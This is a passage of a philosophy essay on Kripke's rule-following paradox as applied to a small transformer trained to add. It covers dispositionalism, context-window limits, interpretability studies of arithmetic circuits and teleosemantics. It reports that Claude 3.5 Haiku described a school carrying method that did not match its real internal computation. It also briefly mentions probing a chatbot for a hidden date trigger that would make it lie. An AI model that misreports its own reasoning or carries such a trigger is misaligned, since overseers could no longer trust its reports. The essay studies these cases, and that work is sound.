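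The table pairs strings, not numbers. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* quotes Kripke's formula for dispositionalism, which is about "numerals denoting particular numbers". The entry pairing "48+7=" with "55" concerns addition only if "48" stands for forty-eight, and the sceptic can ask what makes it stand for that.

Lane thinks the problem arises even earlier, with the signs themselves. No two utterances of "plus" sound exactly alike, so a speaker has to treat them as the same sign, and Lane argues that doing so is already following a rule. A language model avoids part of this difficulty because the software that splits text into tokens gives every "+" the same code. This probably wouldn't satisfy Lane, who holds that rule-followers must be aware of the rule and that mere causes can't make an action a mistake. On that view, no table of outputs could show that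 a model follows a rule. But the awareness requirement is controversial, and dispositionalism faces difficulties even without it.

### Sums that do not fit

Boghossian calls numbers that are too large for a person to take in *inaccessible*. A function that differs from addition only for inaccessible numbers agrees with every answer the person is disposed to give. Shorter notation, such as powers of ten, lets a person take in larger numbers, but some numbers are still inaccessible.

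For the adding model, we can calculate the limit. A sum of two n-digit numbers takes 2n tokens for their digits, two for the signs and up to n + 1 for the answer, which makes 3n + 3. That is 99 tokens for 32 digits and 102 for 33, so 32 digits is the limit when both numbers are equally long. (A 48-digit number still fits if the other number has one digit.)

If every line of the table agrees with addition, every line also agrees with the rule "add, but if both numbers have at least 33 digits, replace the last digit of the sum with 5". The model can read two 33-digit numbers and start its answer, but the context window fills up before the last digit, which is the only digit where the two rules can differ.

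The two rules also agree about which of this model's outputs are mistakes, so the difference between them has no practical effect until someone enlarges the window. Boghossian concludes that if natural facts alone fix what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. That is hard to believe about people, who seem to mean addition however large the numbers are, but easier to accept about a small network.

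*Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports Simon Blackburn's reply that dispositions extend further than this. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person's answer to an enormous sum is the one we would get by repeating the procedures the person is disposed to use. The entry objects that using a procedure is itself following a rule, so Blackburn can't assume it here.

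Boghossian adds that the glass could be exactly the same near Alpha Centauri as on Earth, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe for the largest sums. The entry remarks that someone with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that this doesn't mean they have the potential to become world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* put the point in terms of possible worlds. We decide what someone would do by considering situations close to the actual one, and none of those includes a brain of that size.

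Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) tries to explain our dispositions without supposing that we have giant brains. As Guardo explains, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. People have a *simple* disposition to answer 2 + 2 at once, and a *complex* one to answer 1,091 + 2,906 by working through the columns. They would die before finishing a huge sum, but for each column they are disposed to add the digits and carry correctly. Warren calls this a *composite* disposition to give the sum. Guardo replies that being disposed to do each step is different from being disposed to give the sum, just as buying bricks is different from buying a house.

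The adding model's table contains the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, from which larger sums can be built. A column with a carry can require adding three numbers, such as 3 + 2 + 1. Training didn't include such sums, but we can ask for them in two steps. But the same one-digit sums produce a different function if we leave out the carrying, or if we carry only as far as the 33rd column. So the answer to a huge sum depends on a plan for combining the columns, and the sceptic will ask which plan is the model's.

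### A longer window, a scratchpad or a calculator

Engineers can enlarge a context window, which nobody can do to a brain. Whether the enlarged model's answers show a disposition the model already had depends on how the network encodes positions. Some transformers learn a separate list of numbers for each position. If the adding model is one of these, it has no numbers for position 101, so the engineers must supply them, and different choices could lead to different answers. Guardo imagines a diamond cup that would break if someone first gave it the inner structure of a glass. This doesn't make the cup fragile now. Similarly, answers that depend on new position numbers don't show what the old network was disposed to do.

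Other transformers compute positions with a formula, so the same weights can run on 102 tokens. This is much closer to Blackburn's glass. But the model's disposition on longer inputs may not be to add. Several models that Barman and colleagues tested got almost no sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training. For such a model, Blackburn's reply would count against addition as the rule it follows. Any actual computer also has limited memory, so some sums will still be too long.

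A scratchpad is space where a model writes intermediate steps. Inside a fixed window, it lowers the limit on the length of numbers the model can add, because the steps use up tokens. If the working takes five tokens per column, a sum of two n-digit numbers needs 8n + 3 tokens, and only numbers of up to 12 digits fit. A controlling program outside the window could show the model one column at a time and store the carry. The combined system could then add much longer numbers, but the plan for combining the columns would be in the program rather than in the model.

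The case is stronger if the model itself selects what to read and write next. A finite table of responses, together with unlimited paper, could then determine the answer to every sum, much as a finite list of instructions does for a Turing machine (an idealised computer with an endless tape). Unlimited paper is also an idealisation, but it changes only the model's surroundings. Guardo similarly concedes that people really have the dispositions they would show with a lifelong supply of paper and pencils, because the supply leaves their brains unchanged. But more paper wouldn't remove anyone's persistent tendency to make mistakes.

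When a language model uses a calculator, the network copies the digits into a request and copies the result back. If someone swaps the calculator for one that computes quus instead of plus, the answers change although the weights stay the same. The network alone is disposed to copy, so the disposition to give sums belongs to the network and the calculator together.

### Adding badly or following another rule well

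Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she adds badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, 28 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it.

Nekhaev (2025), in *Katz’s Good Angel versus Kripke’s Evil Demon*, gives a longer example. Adding 6,578,893,478 and 8,978,993,447 without carrying gives 4,446,786,815 instead of the ordinary sum, 15,557,886,925. Someone who writes the smaller number may be following addition incorrectly or following a no-carry rule correctly. Nekhaev argues that dispositionalists can't tell these cases apart. Addition and the no-carry rule give the same answer whenever no column adds up to 10 or more, which is true of infinitely many pairs of numbers.

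The same question arises if the adding model correctly adds numbers of up to 20 digits but uses only the last 20 digits of longer numbers. We could say that it follows addition and fails on long numbers, or that it follows the rule of adding the last 20 digits and never fails. Both descriptions fit the whole table. Simple dispositionalism supports the second, because it identifies a model's rule with whatever function the model computes. But then no model with a fixed table could make a mistake, and following a rule would be no different from conforming to one.

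Warren's solution is to count only some dispositions. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. A disposition is *general* if the speaker gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and *stable* if checking and rechecking tends to produce the same answer. On this account, "+" means addition if people's general and stable dispositions in normal situations yield sums, so someone who forgets a carry while drunk or tired makes a mistake.

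Rechecking makes no difference for the adding model, because the software always picks the most probable token and so repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones. Generality doesn't help either, because the formula that Lane quotes from Warren fills in the speaker's answers one sum at a time, and each 21-digit sum has its own wrong answer. Counting across sums is no better. Of the 10⁶⁴ pairs of numbers with at most 32 digits, only one in 10²⁴ has at most 20 digits in both numbers, so the model's answers would be wrong for nearly all the pairs. Giving more weight to the sums that people actually ask would make the model's rule depend on its users as well as on its dispositions.

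So Warren's account probably implies that this model follows the rule about the last twenty digits. That may be right for a network that shows no other sign of understanding addition. It is harder to accept for Smith, whose mistake is also stable.

Stability also fails to exclude some deviant rules for people. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) describes a rule that requires quaddition on prime-numbered attempts and addition on all others. Someone who always adds breaks this rule only on the prime-numbered attempts, and primes become rarer as numbers increase. About 25 per cent of the first hundred numbers are prime, but fewer than 8 per cent of the first million. So the share of answers that break the rule approaches zero, as Warren's condition requires. The adding model doesn't count its attempts, so a dispositionalist could reasonably exclude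 this rule by requiring a model's rule to depend only on its input.

### Normal conditions for a model

Some normal conditions for a model are easy to specify without mentioning addition. The computer should work properly, the weights should be undamaged and the whole question should reach the network. But a model can meet all these conditions and still get 21-digit sums wrong. Adding the condition that "the numbers are short enough for the model to handle" would help only if "handle" meant "add correctly", which would assume the answer.

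As Berg explains, Warren uses evolutionary history to avoid this kind of circularity. Oxygen doesn't count as interference with our thinking, because our minds evolved in its presence. The corresponding history for the adding model is its training, so normal inputs would be ones that resemble the training record. This gives a limit of 20 digits without mentioning addition. But a 21-digit sum is then not a normal input, so the model's normal dispositions don't settle whether its answer is a mistake.

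Berg argues that defining what is correct in abnormal conditions by what the system would do in normal ones turns Warren's normal conditions into ideal ones and makes the account circular. Berg's example is a speaker who calls cows "horses" on a dark and foggy night. This approach is even less promising for long sums, because the speaker can look at the same cows in daylight, but nobody can give the model the same 21-digit number in 20 digits.

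In *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu make a more general charge of circularity. Someone who reliably answers with sums in normal situations might mean addition and be right, or mean a quus-like function and be wrong. A description of normal situations would have to exclude infinitely many such functions, and they see no way to do this without stipulating that the speaker means addition.

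A defender of Warren could reply that these other possibilities are irrelevant if meaning addition just is having the disposition. Miller and Sultanescu answer in their notes that the dispositionalist still has to explain why a description in neutral terms picks out addition from all those functions. Their objection doesn't rule out such a description, but the neutral descriptions of the adding model considered here either include its failures or don't cover them.

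### From what it would say to what is correct

Kripke's normativity objection is that the meaning of "+" determines what people should answer, whereas a disposition determines only what they will answer. Lane thinks practical reasons can supply the missing "should", because people need to be consistent if they want to communicate. The *Notes* report that Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only this kind of conditional requirement in mind. Boghossian adds that even if the concept of meaning were normative, meaning might still consist in a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in producing the greatest happiness without holding that this is what "good" means.

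Boghossian prefers an objection about explanation. He argues that I am disposed to say 125 because I mean addition. Nothing can explain itself, so meaning addition isn't just having that disposition. Likewise, if following addition is just having a table with such outputs, we explain nothing by saying that the adding model outputs 55 because it follows addition.

*Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* suggests a way around this by treating the disposition as a real state, acquired through learning, that is responsible for the answers and distinct from them. Identifying the state then requires scientific hypotheses. In the adding model, the state would presumably be some structure in the weights.

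Guardo raises a different objection, the *privilege argument*. People are disposed to give one answer when sober and perhaps another when drunk, and they have both dispositions now. Guardo asks why the sober dispositions should determine what they mean by "+". Replying that those dispositions give the right answers would be circular, since which answers are right depends on what "+" means. Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help either, because "ideal" can be defined in several ways that favour different dispositions.

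Guardo asks only for what we expect of other theories that identify one thing with another. For example, neuroscientists who locate general knowledge in the neocortex can cite brain scans and patients with lesions. A dispositionalist would need a comparable reason to let the model's answers up to 20 digits set the standard for longer ones.

Warren admits that some errors may occur even in normal situations, and Berg finds the same gap here. If normal dispositions determine the standard, it is unclear what could make a normal answer wrong. According to the *Notes*, Guardo has since defended a version of dispositionalism that gives up standards of correctness. This view of the adding model would be consistent, but it would mean that the model follows no rule in the sense used here.

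### Taking all the dispositions together

In *Answering Kripke's skeptic* (2024), Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections assume that each word gets its meaning from a separate disposition to use it. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Jackman's alternative as holistic, meaning that all of a person's dispositions together determine what their words mean. For example, Smith may write 28 for 19 + 19, but count 38 marbles when she puts two heaps of 19 together, and then admit her mistake. Her other dispositions give us a reason to call 28 an error.

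This helps a chatbot more than it helps the adding model. A chatbot that gets a long sum wrong may also count objects, check sums by subtraction and accept corrections. The adding model does little except continue sums, so we have almost no other behavior to weigh against its failures.

Holists still have to explain how to decide which dispositions prevail when they conflict. For example, a chatbot might accept a correction that is itself wrong. If we say that its better judgement should prevail, we face Guardo's question again, because we need a reason to call that judgement better. A chatbot with a fixed context window and fixed settings also has only finitely many dispositions, so some deviant rules fit all of them.

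In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve changes the disposition instead. Nobody thinks that understanding "prime" requires being able to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. Båve proposes that understanding "plus" similarly requires only a disposition to accept something obvious. One candidate is the inference that if one group has m members, another has n, and they have no members in common, then together they have m + n. Someone could accept this and still be terrible at long sums, which largely removes the problem of error.

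However, Båve develops the account only for "and", not for addition. A chatbot might well accept the inference about groups, but only for numbers it can read, so the finitude problem would remain. The adding model can't express the inference at all.

### Which system has the disposition

Most chatbots pick each token at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives each correct digit of a 20-digit answer a probability of 0.99, it will get the whole answer right about 82 per cent of the time, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. Over many repetitions of the question, the share of wrong answers stays near 18 per cent instead of approaching zero. The model therefore fails Warren's stability condition, even though it gives the correct digit the highest probability at every step.

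A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If there is only one rival digit at each step, halving the temperature raises the chance of a correct answer to about 99.8 per cent without changing the weights. It would be strange if changing the temperature changed the rule the network follows. We could avoid that result by taking the disposition to be the network's probabilities and treating the random choice as noise. Båve does something similar for neural malfunctions in people by requiring a disposition to hold only "sufficiently often".

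A chatbot's answers also depend on the rest of the prompt. One prompt may ask only for 68 + 57, while another may first define "+" as quus, and a capable model may then answer 5. Guardo's discussion of drugs helps to separate two descriptions of this case. I may now have the disposition to answer 5 *if asked while on LSD*, which differs from a disposition to answer 5 that I would acquire by taking LSD. Similarly, we can treat the definition of quus as part of the question, so that the same weights have both dispositions all along. Or we can treat it as creating a new system, the prompted model, whose disposition is to quadd.

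If the disposition belongs to the weights, they have no single rule for "+", just as a person who knows several notations has no single use for a sign. If it belongs to the prompted model, only the lines of the table that begin with that prompt count. Attributing it to the prompted model also changes the finitude problem. A 40-token prompt leaves 60 tokens of our window for the sum, so only numbers of up to 19 digits are sure to fit.

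A chatbot can also present a persona, a character with its own manner and apparent beliefs. Suppose a user asks it to play a pupil who is learning to add and always forgets to carry, and it answers 28 to 19 + 19. The pupil has made a mistake, but the chatbot has done what the user asked, so we can't judge the output until we know which of the two we are judging. The adding model has no instructions and no persona, so the natural thing to judge is its weights, together with the way of running them.

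### The rules that remain

Suppose the adding model's table gives the correct sum wherever the whole sum fits in the window. The table then excludes quus, the rule about the last twenty digits, and ⊞, which adds 1 to every sum involving a number longer than 20 digits, as descriptions of the model's outputs. It also excludes any rule that differs from addition at a single pair of three-digit numbers. It does not exclude rules that differ from addition only where the sum is too long for the window.

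If dispositionalism is true, the model doesn't follow the excluded rules. Otherwise, the sceptic can still say that the model follows ⊞ and gets every sum with a 21-digit number wrong. The table also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, since two networks that work quite differently could have the same table.

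## Mechanism: the algorithm inside the network

A table of answers doesn't show how a system gets from a question to its answer. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, distinguishes the answers from the method using two terms from the logician Alonzo Church. For squaring, the *function-in-extension* is the set of pairs (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. A *function-in-intension* is a method of finding those pairs, such as multiplying the number by itself. Dispositionalists look for the adding model's rule in its input–output pairs. According to the mechanistic answer to Kripke's sceptic, the rule depends on the method, so the model follows addition if its network runs an algorithm for addition.

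This looks promising because a deviant rule often seems to need extra parts. A network that follows "add, but print 5 if a number has more than 20 digits" must contain something that reacts to a 21st digit. If engineers searched the weights and found no such thing, they could reject the rule without testing every long sum.

The method matters even when the answers are right. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that tapped its hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2. Investigators found that Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, because he picked up unintended cues from people. They learned this by observing more of his behaviour, but we can also look inside a neural network.

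### Kripke on machines

Kripke discussed machines briefly in his 1982 book and at more length in a 1984 lecture, where he gave his own views rather than Wittgenstein's. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports the lecture from a transcript. The lecture argues against functionalism, one version of which compares mental processes to a program that the brain runs.

"Machine" can mean a program or a physical device. A program is abstract, and the text that states it needs interpreting, just as Kripke's instruction to count marbles does. Sprevak points out that even "scan symbol" could mean "squan symbol", where squanning is the same as scanning unless the symbol is "57", in which case the answer is 5.

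A physical device produces a result by turning gears or changing voltages, without interpreting anything. But it is finite and wears out, so no device gives the product of every pair of numbers. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as giving the product for inputs below N and zero otherwise, where N is some number greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive an input for which multiplication and nultiplication differ.

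Finite size is less of an obstacle for addition. Kripke explained in the lecture that a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, can add but cannot multiply. If the digits arrive one column at a time from the right, the automaton only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1, so two states are enough for numbers of any length. The deviant rule does require extra machinery here, because an automaton that carries normally out of the first twenty columns and never again also has to keep count of the columns, which takes about forty states.

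But a real two-state adder will break eventually. Suppose its carry lever jams at the 500th column. We would say that the adder has broken, but someone else could say that it is working perfectly and running the program "carry until column 500". For Burgess, the most important point in the lecture is that a physical object malfunctions only as an implementation of some program, and the sceptic is asking which program that is. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that relative to an eccentric program, a gear that doesn't stick could be the faulty one. We normally settle such questions by asking what the designer intended, but this doesn't help with a device that, as Kripke put it, just fell from the sky.

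### Faults in the chip and in the weights

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the usual account of how physical systems compute functions needs only a minor elaboration to avoid the charge of circularity. A defender of that account could say, for instance, that the adder computes sums because it would print them if it didn't break down. Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends Kripke's argument. According to Feser, Buechner answers that what the machine would have printed without a breakdown depends on which program it is running, which is the question at issue.

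This seems too quick for the two-state adder. We can say "if the lever kept moving as it does now" without mentioning addition, and the machine would then print sums. But this description doesn't explain why the lever's current movement should set the standard rather than its movement after column 500.

In a later paper, *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) applies the argument to ordinary computers. Each step of a machine can count as a normal step in computing one function or as a breakdown in computing another. With two readings per step, a run of 20 steps has 2²⁰ readings, or more than a million. Buechner thinks that unless someone solves this problem, we may never know what computers are.

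For the adding model, we should distinguish the chip from the weights. Engineers designed the chip to multiply and add stored numbers in a specified format. If a stray electrical charge flips a bit and the model prints 56 for 48 + 7, the chip has malfunctioned by its designers' standard, and a second run will probably give 55. But if the weights produce 56 on every healthy chip, each multiplication inside the network is correct, and the chip's design gives us no reason to call the output a mistake. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero likewise hold that whether software can malfunction in the way other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which we analyse it (*On malfunctioning software*, 2014).

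Nobody designed the network's weights one by one, so at the level where addition would be the rule, the network is rather like Kripke's machine that fell from the sky. The comparison is imperfect because engineers did choose the training data and the objective. Whether that choice supplies a standard of correctness is a question about selection, not about the resulting mechanism.

### One device, several computations

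Even if a device never breaks down, what it computes can remain open. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, because we can pair the states the system happens to pass through with the automaton's states. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) rejects this argument on the grounds that the pairing must also cover what the system would have done from other states and with other inputs, which rules out arbitrary pairings with a rock. A pairing for the adding model can meet this requirement, since we can run the model on any input that fits in its context window.

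The philosopher Oron Shagrir uses an example like this one to raise a subtler problem. A device has two inputs and one output, each at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count high as 1 and the other two levels as 0, the device computes "and", because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If we count low as 0 and the other two as 1, the same device computes "or". It works equally reliably under both descriptions, and nothing in its wiring makes one more correct than the other.

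The digits of the adding model raise a similar problem. Take sums of two-digit numbers, writing 7 as 07 and keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Suppose we read each digit as its difference from 9, so that "0" stands for nine and "1" for eight. The model's output "48+07=55" then pairs 51 and 92 with 44. This is wrong for addition, but it fits the rule "add the two numbers, add 1 and keep the last two digits", since 51 + 92 + 1 = 144. The outputs for all other pairs of two-digit numbers fit this rule too. The algorithm that turns digit strings into digit strings is the same on both readings, so it can't be what makes "4" stand for four. The obvious reason to prefer the ordinary reading is that people use the digits that way, which is a fact outside the network.

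### Circuits for modular addition

Researchers have looked most closely at modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, review the earlier findings. Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered that a small transformer placed each number on several circles at once and added angles. Each circle has a frequency f, which is the number of times one goes around it in counting from 0 to n. The network's score for a possible answer c to a + b modulo n is then roughly

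h(c) = the sum, over the frequencies f, of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. If n = 59 and the only frequency is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. With the frequencies 1, 10 and 23, the correct answer scores 3 and the off-by-one answer scores about 0.71.

This method became known as the "clock". Other researchers trained networks with different settings and found a "pizza" method, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Some networks contained both methods. It looked as if training on one task could produce quite different algorithms.

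McCracken and colleagues argue that these are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they model on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its own circle, and the correct answer is the one where the sets overlap. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and simpler layered networks, with different depths, settings and random seeds.

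They also prove that such a network needs few frequencies. When n is 59, five random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer scores lower than the correct one by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. When n is 5,900, nine are enough.

These results show that different circuits can implement the same algorithm, if we describe the algorithm abstractly enough. But they also make it harder to identify a rule with an algorithm. A clock network and a pizza network give the same answers, but whether they run the same algorithm depends on the level of description. Similarly, people who add in columns and people who count on their fingers use different methods, yet we say that both follow the rule for addition. The mechanistic answer is more plausible if it identifies the rule with the function the algorithm computes rather than with the algorithm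 itself.

For modular addition, that function is easy to determine. A network for n = 59 accepts only 59 different numbers, so researchers can check all 3,481 pairs. Ordinary addition has no largest number. To describe the adding model's algorithm, researchers would therefore have to determine how it continues beyond the sums anyone can run.

### Addition in language models

Large language models learn addition as a small part of learning to continue text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several open models to see how they do short sums and other arithmetic. They found that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised list of answers. Individual neurons react to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and each makes the matching answers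 more probable. The model usually gives the correct answer because that answer matches the most patterns.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model outputs 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

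The model's explanation was therefore wrong about its method, although the school method also gives 95. One likely reason is that training teaches a model to write explanations like those in human text and to calculate by whatever internal route predicts the right tokens, without requiring the two to match. If we judged the model by its statement alone, it would seem to follow the carrying rule under Quine's condition, which ties following a rule to being able to state it. But the trace shows that this rule didn't guide the calculation. It would be too strict to conclude that the model doesn't mean addition by "+", since people can also be wrong about how they do sums in their heads.

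Knowing the two pathways also leaves open whether the network always adds correctly. In simplified form, the method picks the number with the right last digit that is nearest to the estimate. This gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 102, the method would give 105 instead of 95. Errors caused by a poor estimate should therefore be multiples of ten.

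But 105 is an error only by the standard of addition. A full trace of the network would describe the steps to 105 and to 95 in the same terms. Anyone who calls the estimate "bad" is comparing it with the sum.

### Many explanations of one small network

A trace like this also simplifies the network, since it picks out some parts and ignores the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one such explanation fits. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

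One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both A and B". Another is "A and not B, or B and not A". They always give the same result but use different steps. If both inputs are 1, then "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both false. So we might hope to tell from the neurons which formula the network uses.

Researchers usually search for an algorithm in one of two ways. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret the neurons in it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copy the activity of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried both methods and accepted only perfect scores.

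| What they searched for | What it had to do | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Compute XOR without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Interpretations of a circuit as logic gates | Match the activity of every neuron in the circuit, layer by layer | about 536 per circuit, on average |
| Places for the steps of two candidate algorithms | Change the output as the algorithm predicts when activity is copied in | 159 in total, with some for each algorithm |

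Together, the circuits and their interpretations give 45,543 explanations, counting those that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 as one. Larger networks had more, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but adding gates beyond four didn't noticeably reduce the number further. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

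These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because circuits that share most of their connections still count separately. All 45,543 explanations also compute XOR, which has only four possible pairs of inputs, so they agree on every input, whereas quus and addition do not. But the explanations do undermine the assumption that there is one algorithm to find.

This could matter more for the adding model, because two circuits might match the network on every sum of up to 20 digits and differ at 21. We could run the whole network at 21 digits to see which circuit predicts its answer, but then we would again be relying on the model's dispositions to choose between mechanisms.

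Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more optimistically that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own internal structure. For them, a faithful explanation must match the network's activity at every layer, not just its outputs. This stricter test might exclude many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted, but it measures the match over a chosen range of inputs. If that range stops at 20 digits, two explanations that differ only on longer sums do equally well.

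Better experiments can sometimes decide between two descriptions. Grzankowski discusses a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any information about the board. They found internal activity that tracked the state of each square. When they altered this activity to represent a changed piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Li and colleagues described the squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network instead encodes them as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. These descriptions are easy to confuse because each follows from the other once we know whose turn it is.

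### Rivals that need their own parts

Knowing the mechanism is most useful for testing a rival rule that requires a computation addition doesn't. For example, the addition model might follow the rule that outputs 5 when a number has more than 20 digits. Researchers can look for activity that appears only when there is a 21st digit, suppress it, and see whether the output changes. They could use the same method to look for a date check in a chatbot that might start lying on a certain day. If they find nothing, the rival rule becomes less likely, but the check could still be spread across many neurons.

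A mechanism can also suggest a rival rule that nobody had considered. Grzankowski describes how Wang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 Small a sentence about John and Mary going to the shops, which broke off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right next word is "Mary", and a model that supplies it seems to understand who gives and who receives. The circuit they found follows a simpler rule. It finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. If that were the whole method, the model would fail on a sentence that also mentions Mary twice, so testers could try one.

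But some deviant rules, such as the one about the last twenty digits, need fewer parts than addition. A network could end up with that rule because training never produced a component for using a 21st digit. Someone inspecting the network would then find no suspicious extra component, because it would instead be missing one that addition needs.

Ordinary computer chips are similar. A former programmer commented on Feser's post that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could tell from its logic gates whether it was built to add or to quadd. Another commenter replied that inspecting a typical computer clearly shows that it does not add, because its results wrap around when they get too large. A 32-bit adder has circuitry for 32 binary digits, so it gives 0 for 4,294,967,295 + 1. The same gates produce this 0 in a program that counts money, where it is a serious mistake, and in programs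 that rely on it. The official rules of the programming language C require it for unsigned 32-bit numbers.

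## Selection: what training reinforced

We can't tell from the gates of a 32-bit adder whether its output of 0 is a mistake, but it would help to know what the circuit is for. We judge parts of the body by their purpose too. A heart that stops pumping has failed, because hearts are there to pump blood. A heart that pumped silently would not have failed, even though hearts normally make a noise.

*Teleosemantics* is the view that what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) uses this idea to give Kripke's sceptic a straight answer.

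### The hoverfly

Millikan agrees with Kripke that a disposition can't set a standard, but thinks a purpose can, because one can fail at it. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition. That purpose can't consist in an inner sentence, since we would then need another rule for reading the sentence. So some purposes must exist without anyone expressing them, and Millikan takes these to be biological. The biological purpose of a trait is, roughly, whatever its earlier copies did that explains why it spread.

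The main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot until a female passes and then darts off to intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land worked out how far it turns:

turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

Here a is the angle of the target's image from the centre of the fly's retina, and v is its speed in degrees per second. An image at 60° moving at 100° per second gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The formula works because females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, and males accelerate at a roughly constant rate. The fly almost certainly doesn't represent the formula, but the mechanism spread because males whose turns fitted the formula caught females. Millikan concludes that conforming to the formula is one of the fly's purposes.

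This standard doesn't depend on what an individual fly does or can do. A blind male has no disposition to make the right turn, but making it is still one of his purposes. If the wind happens to turn a male to the right angle, he conforms to the rule without showing competence in it. The standard also covers new cases. Perhaps no hoverfly has ever seen an image at exactly 60° moving at exactly 100° per second, but the first one to see it should turn 130°.

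The account can also distinguish failing to follow a rule from following a different one. Imagine that all normal male hoverflies don't react when the image moves at between 500° and 510° per second. If their dispositions fixed their rule, the rule would have a gap at those speeds. Millikan says that they follow the ordinary formula but fail to conform to it there, because not reacting never helped a hoverfly reproduce. Simple dispositionalism couldn't make this distinction for Smith, who always forgets to carry.

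Nobody inherits a rule for "+", so Millikan also needs purposes that come from learning. A rat that falls ill after a meal will avoid anything that tastes the same. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan thinks people acquire the purpose of adding in a similar way, through ordinary schooling and inherited mechanisms for forming concepts. She leaves psychologists to explain how those mechanisms work, so her account of "plus" is much sketchier than her account of the fly.

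### Whether gradient descent selects

The adding model has no ancestors, so its history has to come from something else. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it comes from training. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do, so the function of a set of weights is its role in lowering the loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random whereas the optimiser moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, because evolution and training both produce a goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

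A more serious difference is that natural selection works on a population. The mechanisms of hoverflies that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent, the usual kind of optimiser, changes a single network. The closest thing to a population is the set of slightly different networks that the optimiser could have produced but didn't.

Nicholas Shea's theory of representation allows an animal to acquire functions by learning, which would be impossible if functions required a population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single system, and learning from feedback. In each case, the disposition's outcomes help to explain why the system still has it.

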